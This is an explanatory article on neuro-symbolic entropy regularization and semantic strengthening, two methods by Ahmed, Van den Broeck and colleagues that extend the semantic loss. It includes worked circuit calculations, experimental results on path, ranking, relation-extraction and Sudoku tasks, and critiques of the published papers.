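# Neuro-symbolic entropy regularization and semantic strengthening: two methods by Kareem Ahmed, Guy Van den Broeck and colleagues

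## The semantic loss of 2018 and the two problems it left

Neuro-symbolic entropy regularization and semantic strengthening are two methods for training neural networks whose many outputs must together obey a logical rule. For instance, a network that marks a route on a map has to mark squares that join up, and a network that completes a Sudoku may not put two 7s in the same row. "Neuro-symbolic" methods combine neural networks with symbolic logic. Ahmed, Wang and colleagues (2022) proposed the first method in *Neuro-Symbolic Entropy Regularization*, and Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2023) proposed the second in *Semantic Strengthening of Neuro-Symbolic Learning*. Both extend the semantic loss, a training penalty that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017) introduced in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* and presented at the ICML conference in 2018.

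Guy Van den Broeck, the last author of all three papers, is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he directs the Statistical and Relational Artificial Intelligence lab. Kareem Ahmed, the first author of the two later papers, received his doctorate from UCLA in 2024 under Van den Broeck and Kai-Wei Chang. By January 2026 he was at the University of California, Irvine, the affiliation he gave in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026).

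### Many outputs, one object

Structured prediction means predicting many linked variables that together encode one object, such as a path, a ranking or a filled Sudoku. Xu and colleagues used a small case, a grid of 4 by 4 points with 24 edges between neighbouring points. The network receives a start, a destination and a list of missing edges, and it has to find the shortest path. It gives 24 yes-or-no outputs, one per edge. These have about 16.8 million possible combinations, nearly all of which are scattered edges that don't form a path.

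On this task, a plain network got 85.91% of the individual edges right, but only 6.99% of its predictions formed a path from start to destination, and only 5.62% were the correct path. Edge accuracy can be high even when few predictions form a path. On an intact grid, a shortest path between opposite corners uses 6 of the 24 edges, so a network that switched every edge off would still be right about 18 of them (75%). A prediction that misses one edge in the middle of the path gets 23 of the 24 right but doesn't connect the start to the destination. If a network were right about each edge 85.91% of the time and its mistakes were independent, it would get all 24 right in only about 2.6% of cases.

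For this reason, papers in this line of work report two other numbers. Exact accuracy is the share of test cases in which the whole object is correct. The validity rate is the share of predictions that satisfy the rule, whether or not they are correct.

### The loss

The rule is a constraint written as a formula in Boolean logic, and a combination of outputs that satisfies it is called a valid output. The semantic loss measures how much probability the network gives to valid outputs. Computing it requires a probability for every combination, but the network supplies only one number per variable.

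The usual bridge is to assume independent outputs: given the input, the output variables are statistically independent of one another. Write pᵢ for the network's probability that variable i is true. The probability of a whole combination y is then a product with one factor per variable:

P(y) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where qᵢ = pᵢ if variable i is true in y, and qᵢ = 1 − pᵢ if it is false.

The assumption is a strong one, and critics later made it the centre of a dispute. What it buys is that n numbers fix the probabilities of all 2ⁿ combinations. The constraint probability is the sum of P(y) over all valid outputs y, and the semantic loss is its negative logarithm:

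semantic loss = −log (constraint probability).

The semantic loss is 0 if all the probability lies on valid outputs, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. During training, the experimenter adds it to the ordinary loss with a tuned weight. It needs no labels because it depends only on the network's outputs and the constraint.

Xu and colleagues listed conditions that a loss for logical constraints ought to meet and proved that only the semantic loss meets them all, up to a constant factor. One condition is that a stricter constraint can never have a lower loss. For example, every path is also a tree, so the loss for requiring a path must be at least as high as the loss for requiring a tree. The condition also implies that two formulas with the same meaning always have the same loss, a property that fuzzy logic, the common alternative, lacks. Another condition is that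 when the constraint fixes a single variable, the semantic loss must equal the usual cross-entropy loss for that label, up to the constant. The uniqueness proof depends on these conditions, and one of them requires the losses of constraints on separate variables to add up. Applied to single variables, that condition amounts to independent outputs, so the theorem does not justify the independence assumption.

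### Why the sum is hard

Computing the constraint probability is #P-hard in general. The class #P contains problems of counting solutions rather than deciding whether one exists. Suppose the network gives each of n Boolean variables probability ½. Each combination of values then has probability 1/2ⁿ, so the constraint probability is the number of valid outputs divided by 2ⁿ. A method that computes this probability for any constraint can therefore count the solutions of any Boolean formula, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that in general.

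Summing over the valid outputs one at a time is impractical for all but small constraints. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck cite a count of 6.67 × 10²¹ valid 9-by-9 Sudoku grids, and training would require repeating the sum for every example at every step.

### Logical circuits

Xu and colleagues avoided the enumeration by compiling the constraint into a logical circuit, an acyclic graph whose inner nodes are AND and OR gates and whose leaves are variables or their negations. They put the network's probabilities at the leaves (pᵢ for a variable, 1 − pᵢ for its negation), then multiply at every AND gate and add at every OR gate. The value at the top is the probability of the constraint.

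For an arbitrary circuit this recipe gives wrong answers. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction*, list three properties that matter:

- In a decomposable circuit, the inputs of an AND gate never share a variable. This makes multiplication correct, because under independent outputs the probabilities of events about separate variables multiply. Without it, a gate for "A and A" with P(A) = 0.3 would yield 0.09.
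- In a deterministic circuit, at most one input of an OR gate can be true at a time. This makes addition correct. Without it, "A or B" with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5 would come out as 0.8, when the true value is 0.65, because the sum counts the case where both hold twice.
- In a smooth circuit, all inputs of an OR gate contain the same variables, so that the branches describe complete alternatives over one set of variables. Together with decomposability, it allows sums over any chosen set of variables in a single pass.

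Decomposability and determinism are already enough to compute the constraint probability efficiently. *A Knowledge Compilation Map* (Darwiche and Marquis, 2002) compares many such circuit languages by which questions can be answered quickly in each. Decomposability alone allows a fast check of whether any valid output exists. Adding determinism allows the valid outputs to be counted in time polynomial in the size of the circuit, and every language in the comparison that supports fast counting is deterministic.

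A pass up the circuit takes time proportional to the circuit's size, and a second pass down gives the derivatives needed for training. Compilation, the slow step, happens only once because a new input changes only the numbers at the leaves.

Compilation does not remove the hardness of the problem, because in the worst case the compiled circuit is exponentially larger than the formula. Compilation helps when a constraint has repeated sub-problems, because the circuit can store each one once and reuse it.

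### A worked example

Ahmed, Wang and colleagues illustrate the computation with the constraint "A and B imply C", which could mean "if it is an animal and it barks, it is a dog". Suppose the network outputs P(A) = 0.3, P(B) = 0.5 and P(C) = 0.2 for a picture. The circuit splits on C. If C is true, A and B can take any values. If C is false, A and B can't both be true, so either A is true and B is false, or A is false and B can take either value.

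| Gate | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A or not A | 0.3 + 0.7 | 1 |
| B or not B | 0.5 + 0.5 | 1 |
| C, with A and B free | 0.2 × 1 × 1 | 0.2 |
| A and not B | 0.3 × 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Not A, with B free | 0.7 × 1 | 0.7 |
| A and B not both true | 0.15 + 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Not C, with A and B not both true | 0.8 × 0.85 | 0.68 |
| Top gate (OR) | 0.2 + 0.68 | 0.88 |

The constraint probability is 0.88, and the semantic loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.128. A direct check agrees: of the eight combinations only one is invalid, a barking animal that is not a dog, and its probability is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.12. (The appendix of the 2022 paper attaches C and "not C" to the wrong branches in the last step of its construction. The figure with the 0.88 has them right.)

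The gate "B or not B" always equals 1 and is included for smoothness, so that the branch for "not A" also contains B. It doesn't change the probability, but it matters for the entropy that the 2022 method computes on the same circuit.

The derivatives of the loss show that it falls by about 0.45 per unit decrease in P(A), 0.27 per unit decrease in P(B) and 0.17 per unit increase in P(C). Without a label, training on this picture would therefore mainly lower the predicted probability of an animal, and only slightly raise that of a dog. All three changes make the rule easier to satisfy, but the rule contains no information about which of them is correct.

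### What the 2018 paper tested

Xu and colleagues first tried the loss on ordinary image classification with few labels. The constraint was that each image belongs to exactly one class, and the semantic loss used it to provide a training signal on unlabelled images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the loss raised a simple network's accuracy from 78.46% to 98.38% with 100 labelled images, just below the 98.94% of ladder networks, a leading method of the time. On FASHION, a set of clothing pictures, accuracy rose from 69.45% to 86.74%, against 81.46% for ladder networks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the loss raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 77.13% to 81.79% with 4,000 labels, though this was a single run, and the paper mentions a newer competitor about 5 points better. When every image was labelled, the loss made practically no difference.

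This weak rule may help so much because satisfying it amounts to making a confident choice. With ten classes at probability 0.1 each, the constraint probability is only 0.39 and the loss is 0.95. The loss comes near 0 only if one class is close to certain and the other nine are close to impossible. Xu and colleagues also replaced the semantic loss with plain entropy regularization, which rewards confidence and uses no logic, and still reached 96.27% on MNIST with 100 labels. Most of the gain there seems to come from confidence.

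The two tests with richer constraints bear more directly on structured prediction. The grid task had 1,600 examples, with a third of the edges missing from each grid. The other test used the sushi preferences of 5,000 people. The network saw how a person ranked six kinds of sushi and predicted the order of four more. It had 16 yes-or-no outputs ("item i is at position j"), and only 24 of their 65,536 combinations are valid rankings.

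| Task | Training | Exact accuracy | Single labels correct | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | Plain network | 5.62% | 85.91% | 6.99% |
| Grid paths | With semantic loss | 28.51% | 83.14% | 69.89% |
| Sushi rankings | Plain network | 1.01% | 75.78% | 2.72% |
| Sushi rankings | With semantic loss | 13.59% | 72.43% | 55.28% |

The validity rate rose tenfold on the grids and twentyfold on the rankings, while single-label accuracy fell by about 3 points. Xu and colleagues deliberately chose simple networks and did not aim for record scores. They reported no error margins for either task, and the grid test set has only 320 cases, but sampling noise hardly explains a jump from 7% to 70%.

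More than half of the valid grid paths were not the shortest, and about three quarters of the valid rankings were wrong. The constraint cannot help pick the correct answer from the valid ones, since it allows every path between the two points and every order of the four items.

### Two problems

The semantic loss depends only on the total probability of the valid outputs, not on how that total is spread among them. In the barking animal example, one network might give A, B and C probability 1 each, which puts all the probability on a single valid output. Another might give C probability 1 and A and B probability ½ each, which spreads the probability evenly over four valid outputs. Both have a semantic loss of 0, although the second network gives only even odds that the picture shows an animal and that it barks. This problem is harder to notice with the "exactly one class" constraint, because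 the semantic loss then penalizes an undecided network anyway, but it appears with looser constraints. Entropy regularization was the obvious remedy, but Xu and colleagues knew of no straightforward way to extend it to complex constraints. In 2022, Ahmed, Wang and colleagues provided one by measuring the spread over valid outputs only.

The other problem is the size of the circuit, which must be small enough to build and to evaluate at every training step. Ahmed (2024), in his doctoral thesis *Neuro-Symbolic AI*, concedes that many constraints lack the structure for such a circuit. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck say that the circuit approach does not scale to large grids, large matching problems and full Sudokus, among other cases. For such constraints the semantic loss is well defined, but there is no practical way to compute it. Xu and colleagues had left approximations to future work,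 suggesting, among other things, relaxing the constraint or looking at random subsets of the variables. Semantic strengthening instead splits the constraint into parts with small circuits and, during training, joins the parts that depend on each other most.

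## Neuro-symbolic entropy regularization, 2022

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log P(y),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Ten equally likely classes have an entropy of ln 10, about 2.30 nats, and the entropy is 0 if one class has all the probability. Entropy regularization adds this quantity to the training loss. The loss then falls when the network makes confident predictions, even on inputs without labels.

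Grandvalet and Bengio (2005), in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, proposed minimizing entropy for classification with few labels. Their reasoning depends on the cluster assumption that examples of one class lie close together, with few examples in the gaps between classes. A network's predictions are uncertain for inputs near its boundary between two classes. If the boundary runs through a crowded region, many predictions are uncertain and the average entropy is high. Minimizing the entropy therefore moves the boundary into a gap, which can be found without labels.

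They tried this on artificial data with two overlapping clusters in 50 dimensions. When each cluster was a class, the unlabelled examples lowered the average error from 14.9% to 14.1%, compared with 10.4% for a classifier that had every label. The unlabelled examples helped most when the classes overlapped little. In another test, the true boundary cut each cluster in half, so the assumption was false. The unlabelled examples then made almost no difference, because cross-validation set the weight of the entropy term close to zero.

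### Confidence in the wrong combination

In structured prediction, each combination of outputs acts as a separate class, and the full entropy is computed over all combinations, valid and invalid. If the outputs are independent, it equals the sum of the entropies of the individual variables. Minimizing it therefore pushes each probability towards 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, regardless of the other variables.

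Minimizing the full entropy can lead a network to break a rule. Suppose the rule is that a barking animal is a dog, and the network gives "animal" probability 0.9, "barks" 0.8 and "dog" 0.4. Minimizing the full entropy raises the first two and lowers the third, so the network becomes confident that it sees a barking animal that is not a dog, which is the only combination the rule forbids. Adding a semantic loss would push the probability of "dog" up again, but the entropy term would still push it down.

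Ahmed, Wang and colleagues restrict the entropy to valid outputs. They divide the probability of each valid output by the constraint probability, so that the valid outputs together have probability 1, and take the entropy of the result:

H(Y | constraint) = −Σ P(y | constraint) log P(y | constraint),

where the sum runs over valid outputs only. This is the neuro-symbolic entropy. In the example, the barking dog has probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.288 out of a constraint probability of 0.568, or about 51% of the valid total, more than any other valid output. Minimizing the neuro-symbolic entropy from this starting point raises all three probabilities, including that of "dog".

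Neuro-symbolic entropy is as hard to compute as the constraint probability. If each of M valid outputs has probability 1/M, the entropy is log M. In the sushi task, which has 24 valid rankings, it is ln 24, or about 3.18 nats, when every output of the network is ½. Computing the entropy for an arbitrary constraint would therefore again mean counting valid outputs.

### The algorithm

The way around this is again the logical circuit. Ahmed, Wang and colleagues compute the entropy from the leaves upwards with one rule for each kind of node:

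- At a variable or its negation, the entropy is 0, because the value is fixed.
- At an AND gate, the entropy is the sum of the entropies of the inputs. The inputs share no variables, and under independent outputs the entropies of separate parts add up.
- At an OR gate, the entropy is that of the choice between the inputs, plus the average entropy of the inputs: −Σ wᵢ log wᵢ + Σ wᵢ Hᵢ. Here Hᵢ is the entropy of input i, and the weight wᵢ is the probability of that input divided by the probability of the whole gate.

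The OR rule works because each valid output belongs to exactly one input of the gate. Picking a valid output at random is therefore the same as picking an input and then an output within it, so the uncertainties of the two steps add up. The division by the gate's probability is easy to miss because the only mention of it in the 2022 paper is a remark that all probabilities are implicitly conditional on the constraint.

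In the earlier example, P(A) = 0.3, P(B) = 0.5, P(C) = 0.2 and the constraint has probability 0.88. At the top gate, the branch with C has weight 0.2/0.88 = 0.227 and the branch without C has weight 0.68/0.88 = 0.773.

| Gate | Entropy of the choice | Entropy from the inputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or not A | 0.611 | 0 | 0.611 |
| B or not B | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| C, with A and B free | none (AND) | 0 + 0.611 + 0.693 | 1.304 |
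| A and not B | none (AND) | 0 + 0 | 0 |
| Not A, with B free | none (AND) | 0 + 0.693 | 0.693 |
| A and B not both true | 0.466 | 0.176 × 0 + 0.824 × 0.693 | 1.037 |
| Not C, with A and B not both true | none (AND) | 0 + 1.037 | 1.037 |
| Top gate (OR) | 0.536 | 0.227 × 1.304 + 0.773 × 1.037 | 1.634 |

The result is about 1.63 nats. (The paper gives 1.64, which comes from first rounding the two branches to 1.30 and 1.04.) The gate "B or not B" now contributes 0.693. Without it, the branch for "not A" would seem to have no uncertainty, although B could still be true or false.

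The full entropy in the same example is 0.611 + 0.693 + 0.500 = 1.80 nats. In general, it consists of three parts:

full entropy = entropy of "valid or invalid" + constraint probability × neuro-symbolic entropy + (1 − constraint probability) × entropy among the invalid outputs.

With the numbers above, this is 0.367 + 0.88 × 1.634 + 0.12 × 0 = 1.80. The formula also shows the problem with full entropy, because the first term falls just as much when the probability of a valid output approaches 0 as when it approaches 1. If that probability is 1, the full and restricted entropies are equal, so the restriction matters only when the network assigns some probability to invalid outputs.

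Two errors in the 2022 paper could mislead someone who implements the method from it. The algorithm listing lacks the minus sign before the entropy of the choice at an OR gate. As written, it returns the neuro-symbolic entropy with its sign reversed, so a network minimizing it would spread its probability as widely as possible over the valid outputs. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues restored the sign in their 2024 chapter. The text and figure caption of the worked example also give the entropy of an AND gate as the product of its inputs' entropies, while the derivation and the numbers in the figure use the sum. For the gate "C, with A and B free", any product would be 0 because C has entropy 0. The caption in the 2024 chapter still has "product".

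One pass up the circuit computes the probabilities and another computes the entropies, so the amount of computation grows linearly with the size of the circuit. If a constraint's circuit is too large for the semantic loss, it is also too large for this method.

### Why the semantic loss has to stay

The neuro-symbolic entropy does not measure the total probability of the valid outputs. For example, a traffic light may not be red and green at once, but a network gives red probability 1 and green probability 0.99. The only valid output with nonzero probability is "red, not green", at 0.01. It has all the probability among the valid outputs, so the neuro-symbolic entropy is 0, the best possible value. But the constraint probability is 0.01, and the semantic loss is about 4.6.

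The semantic loss has the opposite problem, since it is 0 both for a network certain of a barking dog and for one certain of the dog but undecided about the rest. The neuro-symbolic entropy is 0 for the first network and ln 4 = 1.39 nats for the second. For this reason, Ahmed, Wang and colleagues added the entropy term to the semantic loss in all their experiments. They also trained networks with the semantic loss plus the full entropy, and comparing against these networks isolates the effect of the restriction.

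### Extracting relations from text with few labels

The first task was to find entities in a sentence, such as people or organisations, and the relation between them. The constraint lists which types of entity each relation can connect. The network turns each word into a vector that depends on its context, predicts the type of each entity, and then predicts the relation from the vectors and the predicted types.

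Ahmed, Wang and colleagues used two datasets, ACE05 and SciERC. ACE05 has 7 entity types and 18 relations in texts of several genres, and SciERC has 6 entity types and 7 relations in texts from the proceedings of 12 AI conferences and workshops. They trained the network on 3 to 75 labelled examples per relation and on the rest of the training set without labels.

The baselines were the semantic loss alone, the semantic loss with full entropy, a network trained only on the labelled examples, self-training, and the product t-norm. In self-training, an integer program fills in the most likely labels that satisfy the constraint, and the network then trains on them. The product t-norm is a penalty from fuzzy logic, which replaces logical operators with arithmetic.

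A prediction counts as correct if the relation and its entities are all correct. Ahmed, Wang and colleagues label the scores F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) in the caption of their published table, but describe them in the text as the percentage of fully correct predictions.

| Dataset | Labels per relation | Labelled data only | Semantic loss | + full entropy | + neuro-symbolic entropy |
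|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE05 | 3 | 4.92 ± 1.12 | 12.00 ± 3.81 | 14.80 ± 3.70 | 14.72 ± 1.57 |
| ACE05 | 5 | 7.24 ± 1.75 | 14.92 ± 3.14 | 15.78 ± 1.90 | 18.38 ± 2.50 |
| ACE05 | 10 | 13.66 ± 0.18 | 22.23 ± 3.64 | 23.34 ± 4.07 | 26.41 ± 0.49 |
| ACE05 | 15 | 15.07 ± 1.79 | 27.35 ± 3.10 | 28.09 ± 1.46 | 31.17 ± 1.68 |
| ACE05 | 25 | 21.65 ± 3.41 | 30.78 ± 0.68 | 31.13 ± 2.26 | 35.85 ± 0.75 |
| ACE05 | 50 | 28.96 ± 0.98 | 36.76 ± 1.40 | 36.05 ± 1.00 | 37.62 ± 2.17 |
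| ACE05 | 75 | 33.02 ± 1.17 | 38.49 ± 1.74 | 39.39 ± 1.21 | 41.28 ± 0.46 |
| SciERC | 3 | 2.71 ± 1.10 | 6.47 ± 1.02 | 6.26 ± 1.21 | 6.19 ± 2.40 |
| SciERC | 5 | 2.94 ± 1.00 | 9.31 ± 0.76 | 8.49 ± 0.85 | 8.11 ± 3.66 |
| SciERC | 10 | 3.49 ± 1.80 | 11.50 ± 1.53 | 11.12 ± 1.22 | 13.17 ± 1.08 |
| SciERC | 15 | 3.56 ± 1.10 | 12.97 ± 2.86 | 14.10 ± 2.79 | 15.47 ± 2.19 |
| SciERC | 25 | 8.83 ± 1.00 | 14.07 ± 2.33 | 17.25 ± 2.75 | 17.45 ± 1.52 |
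| SciERC | 50 | 12.32 ± 3.00 | 20.47 ± 2.50 | 22.42 ± 0.43 | 22.14 ± 1.46 |
| SciERC | 75 | 12.49 ± 2.60 | 23.72 ± 0.38 | 24.37 ± 1.62 | 25.11 ± 1.03 |

Neuro-symbolic entropy beats the plain semantic loss in 12 of the 14 rows. Its average advantage is 3.3 points on ACE05 and 1.3 on SciERC, including the two rows where it does worse. It beats full entropy in 10 of the 14 rows, but by an average of only half a point on SciERC.

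Many of these gaps are small compared with the reported spread. The new method's range is entirely above the semantic loss's range in only three rows, all on ACE05 (10, 25 and 75 labels). The clearest gain is on ACE05 with 25 labels, where the method is 5 points ahead and both spreads are below 1. Still, noise alone would probably not put the method ahead in 12 of 14 rows, so the overall gain on ACE05 looks real and the one on SciERC plausible.

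The exceptions are the settings with the fewest labels. On SciERC with 3 or 5 labels per relation, the new method scores below both the plain semantic loss and the product t-norm, which reaches 6.50 with 3 labels and 8.86 with 5. The entropy term strengthens whichever valid output the network already prefers, and with so few labels that output is usually wrong. The spread of 3.66 at 5 labels is consistent with runs settling on different answers, but it also makes the comparison uncertain.

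Ahmed, Wang and colleagues also write that the semantic loss beats the three simpler baselines "across the board". This is slightly overstated, since the product t-norm scores higher on SciERC with 3 labels (6.50 against 6.47) and 15 labels (13.38 against 12.97).

### Grid paths and sushi rankings

The other three tasks had labels for every training example. Ahmed, Wang and colleagues regard this as the harder test, because with partly labelled data the extra loss can use examples that a purely supervised baseline cannot. The first two tasks are the 4-by-4 grids and the sushi rankings from the semantic loss paper, with the same amounts of data.

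| Task | Training | Exact accuracy | Single labels correct | Validity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid paths | Plain network | 5.6% | 85.9% | 7.0% |
| Grid paths | Semantic loss | 28.5% | 83.1% | 69.9% |
| Grid paths | + full entropy | 29.0% | 83.8% | 75.2% |
| Grid paths | + neuro-symbolic entropy | 30.1% | 83.0% | 91.6% |
| Sushi rankings | Plain network | 1.0% | 75.8% | 2.7% |
| Sushi rankings | Semantic loss | 15.0% | 72.4% | 69.8% |
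| Sushi rankings | + full entropy | 17.5% | 71.8% | 80.2% |
| Sushi rankings | + neuro-symbolic entropy | 18.2% | 71.5% | 96.0% |

The entity-relation and grid scores are the same in the January 2022 preprint and the version published at the UAI conference that year. The sushi scores here come from the preprint, and the 2024 chapter repeats them.

On both tasks, the validity rate rose by more than 20 points over the semantic loss, but exact accuracy rose by only 2 to 3 points. On the 320 grids in the test set, the entropy term produced about 70 more valid paths but only about 5 more correct ones, and the difference in correct paths is well within sampling noise. For the 1,000 people in the sushi test set, it produced 262 more valid rankings and 32 more correct ones. The share of valid predictions that were correct fell from 41% to 33% on the grids and from 21% to 19% on the rankings.

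Much of the rise in validity probably comes from how a network's probabilities are turned into a prediction. When outputs are independent, rounding each one to 0 or 1 gives the most probable combination. If the network spreads its probability over two routes, rounding can produce pieces of both, or a path with a gap. Concentrating the probability on one valid route prevents this, even if the route is wrong. Minimizing full entropy also pushes the outputs towards 0 or 1, but the resulting combination can be invalid, and validity rates with this method are about 16 points lower on both tasks.

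Neither table has error margins, which would have been useful because the semantic-loss baseline for the sushi task changed between papers. In the 2018 results of Xu and colleagues, the semantic loss reached 13.59% exact accuracy and a validity rate of 55.28%. In 2022 the same loss on the same data reached 15.0% and 69.8%, while the plain network's results stayed the same. A change of tuning, or just a new run, can therefore apparently shift the validity rate by 14 points, more than half of what the entropy term adds.

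*Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2022), whose method builds the constraint into the network's last layer, repeats the same scores except for the semantic loss's validity rate on the grids. It lists that rate as 75.2%, which is probably a copying error because the original table gives that value for full entropy.

### Warcraft paths

The last task comes from *Differentiation of Blackbox Combinatorial Solvers* (2019). Its 10,000 training images are randomly generated terrain maps in the style of the computer game Warcraft II. Each tile has a weight that depends on its terrain (lower for earth than for water, for example), and the network is not given the weights. The label marks the tiles on the path with the lowest total weight from the top left corner to the bottom right. The task is still in use, for instance in *Casper* (2026).

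In the original set-up, the network estimates a cost for every tile, and Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, computes the route, so the output is always a path. Ahmed, Wang and colleagues made the task harder by having the network, a ResNet-18, mark the tiles on the route itself. For a map of 12 by 12 tiles, it gives 144 yes-or-no outputs, which need not form a path. Several paths often share the lowest cost, so exact accuracy here counts any of them as correct.

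| Training | Exact accuracy | Validity rate | Single labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 44.8% | 56.9% | 97.7% |
| Semantic loss | 50.9% | 67.4% | 97.7% |
| + full entropy | 51.5% | 67.7% | 97.6% |
| + neuro-symbolic entropy | 55.0% | 69.8% | 97.9% |

Exact accuracy rises by 4.1 points over the semantic loss and the validity rate by only 2.4, the reverse of the pattern on the smaller tasks. The share of valid paths that are optimal rises from 76% to 79%. Full entropy adds almost nothing. These results are the paper's best evidence that the method can make predictions more accurate, and not just more often valid, when all labels are available. But three in ten predictions are still not valid paths, compared with fewer than one in ten on the small grids.

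It is less clear how much the method adds to a plain network, because published scores for the plain network differ widely. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck use the same 44.8% in 2023. *Semantic Probabilistic Layers* reports 55.0% for a plain ResNet-18 on maps of the same size, which equals the entropy method's score, and 59.4% for the semantic loss. It measures exact matches with the label, a stricter test than optimal cost, so the choice of measure can't explain the higher scores. *A-NeSI* (2022), a paper on approximate inference for such tasks, reports 23.0% for a plain ResNet-18. The gain of 4.1 points therefore comes from a comparison within one set of experiments and may not carry over to a better-tuned baseline.

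The 55.0% is also far below the best result on these maps. The top methods in *A-NeSI* reach 97% to 99% by learning the cost of each tile, which builds in the rule that a path should have a low total cost. The constraint of Ahmed, Wang and colleagues covers only what counts as a path, so their network has to learn from the labels alone which paths have a low cost.

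## Semantic strengthening, 2023

Semantic strengthening targets constraints that are too large to compile as a whole, such as the 9-by-9 Sudoku, which has 6.67 × 10²¹ valid grids. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026), which compares approximation methods, reports that no existing compiler produces a usable circuit for the 9-by-9 puzzle. Even the 6-by-6 version, with 28,200,960 valid grids, is too large for the type of compiler that Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck used.

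The semantic loss may also help most when constraints are very strict. In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026), where language models wrote the constraints, the loss changed F1 scores by at most 0.02 on average but raised them by 0.11 to 0.15 on Sudoku.

### Objections to fuzzy logic and sampling

Fuzzy logic replaces logical operators with arithmetic and needs no circuit. In the product t-norm, "A and B" becomes a × b, and "A or B" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the probabilities of A and B. The Gödel t-norm uses the smaller of a and b for "A and B". The amount of computation grows only linearly with the length of the formula.

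Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck object that the result depends on how the formula is written. For example, "(A or B) and (A or not B)" means the same as "A". If A and B both have probability 0.5, the short version gives 0.5. The long version gives 0.75 for each half and 0.5625 in total, which is not the probability that the rule holds.

Random sampling preserves the meaning of the rules, since it draws combinations from the network's distribution and counts how many are valid. But if a network gives all nine digits the same probability in every cell, a random Sudoku grid is valid with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁵⁶. Practically every sample then breaks the rules and provides no signal for improving the network. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck also expect a problem when a network almost always satisfies the rules, because it rarely produces a violation to learn from.

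Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt partly qualify this in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024). They trained a network to add four-digit numbers from images of the digits. Gradients (the directions in which training changes the network) estimated from samples were useless at first, but close to the exact ones after about 700 training steps. They also proved that sampling can still fail for large constraints, because nearly all the outputs may have to be right before it works.

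### Multiplying the clause probabilities

Strengthening starts by splitting the constraint into clauses that must all hold. A clause can be as large as "the digits in row 1 are all different", provided that it has a small circuit. The starting approximation treats the clauses as independent, given the network's outputs for an input:

constraint probability ≈ P(clause 1) × P(clause 2) × … × P(clause n).

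The loss is then the sum of the clauses' semantic losses. The product of the clauses' probabilities equals the constraint's probability if no two clauses share a variable, or if the network is certain about every output. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck rely on a good network being nearly certain, but acknowledge that the clauses remain dependent when the network is imperfect.

This is still close to fuzzy logic. As Maene and colleagues point out, the product t-norm computes the same product when each clause is a simple list of alternatives joined by OR. Semantic strengthening improves on fuzzy logic by computing the exact probabilities of larger clauses.

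The result also still depends on how the rule is split, as a calculation that is not in the paper shows. Suppose again that all nine digits are equally likely in every cell. If Sudoku is written as 810 clauses of the form "these two cells differ", each with probability 8/9, multiplying the probabilities gives an estimate of about 7 × 10³⁵ valid grids, which is 14 orders of magnitude too high. If it is written as 27 clauses, one for each row, column and box, each with probability 0.00094, the estimate is about 0.00003 valid grids, which is 26 orders of magnitude too low.

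Separate clauses can also pull a shared variable in opposite directions. Suppose that a row in a 4-by-4 Sudoku still needs a 2 and a 4, and a column that crosses it still needs a 2 and a 3. The cell where they cross must be 2. But if the network already favours 2 for the row's other empty cell, the row clause becomes more probable when the shared cell moves towards 4. The column clause meanwhile pushes it towards 2. A circuit for both clauses together would contain only the combinations with a 2 in that cell. (The paper has a similar example, but its text and figure caption disagree about the digits.)

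### Choosing which clauses to join

With more computing time, some clauses can be joined into one and given an exact joint probability. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck choose the pairs for which the independence assumption causes the largest error. For a given input, each of two clauses either holds or fails, which makes four cases. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the true probabilities of the four cases and those that independence would imply:

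error = Σ P(x, y) log [P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y))].

Here x and y are the truth values of the two clauses, and the quantity is their mutual information. It is 0 if the clauses are independent, and it grows the more we can infer about one from the other. The probabilities come from the network's outputs for one input, so the method averages the result over a sample of training inputs to get the conditional mutual information.

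If A, B and C are each true with probability 0.5, the clauses "not both A and B" and "not both B and C" each hold with probability 0.75. Both hold if B is false (0.5), or if B is true and A and C are false (0.125), so their joint probability is 0.625.

| Case | True probability | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| Only the first holds | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| Only the second holds | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
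| Both fail | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

The mutual information is 0.051 nats, or 0.074 bits. Only the probabilities of the two clauses and of their conjunction require a circuit. The rest follow from these three by arithmetic. For instance, the probability that both clauses fail is 1 − 0.75 − 0.75 + 0.625 = 0.125.

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck's published algorithm listing has a minus sign before the last term. With that sign, this example would give −1.125, and the next step would take the logarithm of a negative number.

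### The training loop

The method alternates between ordinary training and joining clauses:

1. Train the network for η epochs (passes through the training data) with the current clauses.
2. Compute the conditional mutual information of every pair of clauses that share a variable. Other pairs are independent and score 0.
3. Select the κ pairs with the highest scores.
4. Replace the selected clauses with their conjunctions and resume training.
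5. Repeat until the computing budget τ runs out.

Selected pairs can overlap. If clause 1 pairs with clause 2, and clause 2 with clause 3, all three become one clause. The published listing omits this grouping and joins one pair at a time, which fails when a clause appears in two pairs.

If the clauses are the 27 rows, columns and boxes of a Sudoku, 135 of the 351 pairs share a cell and need a score. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of clauses, which later proved a serious limit.

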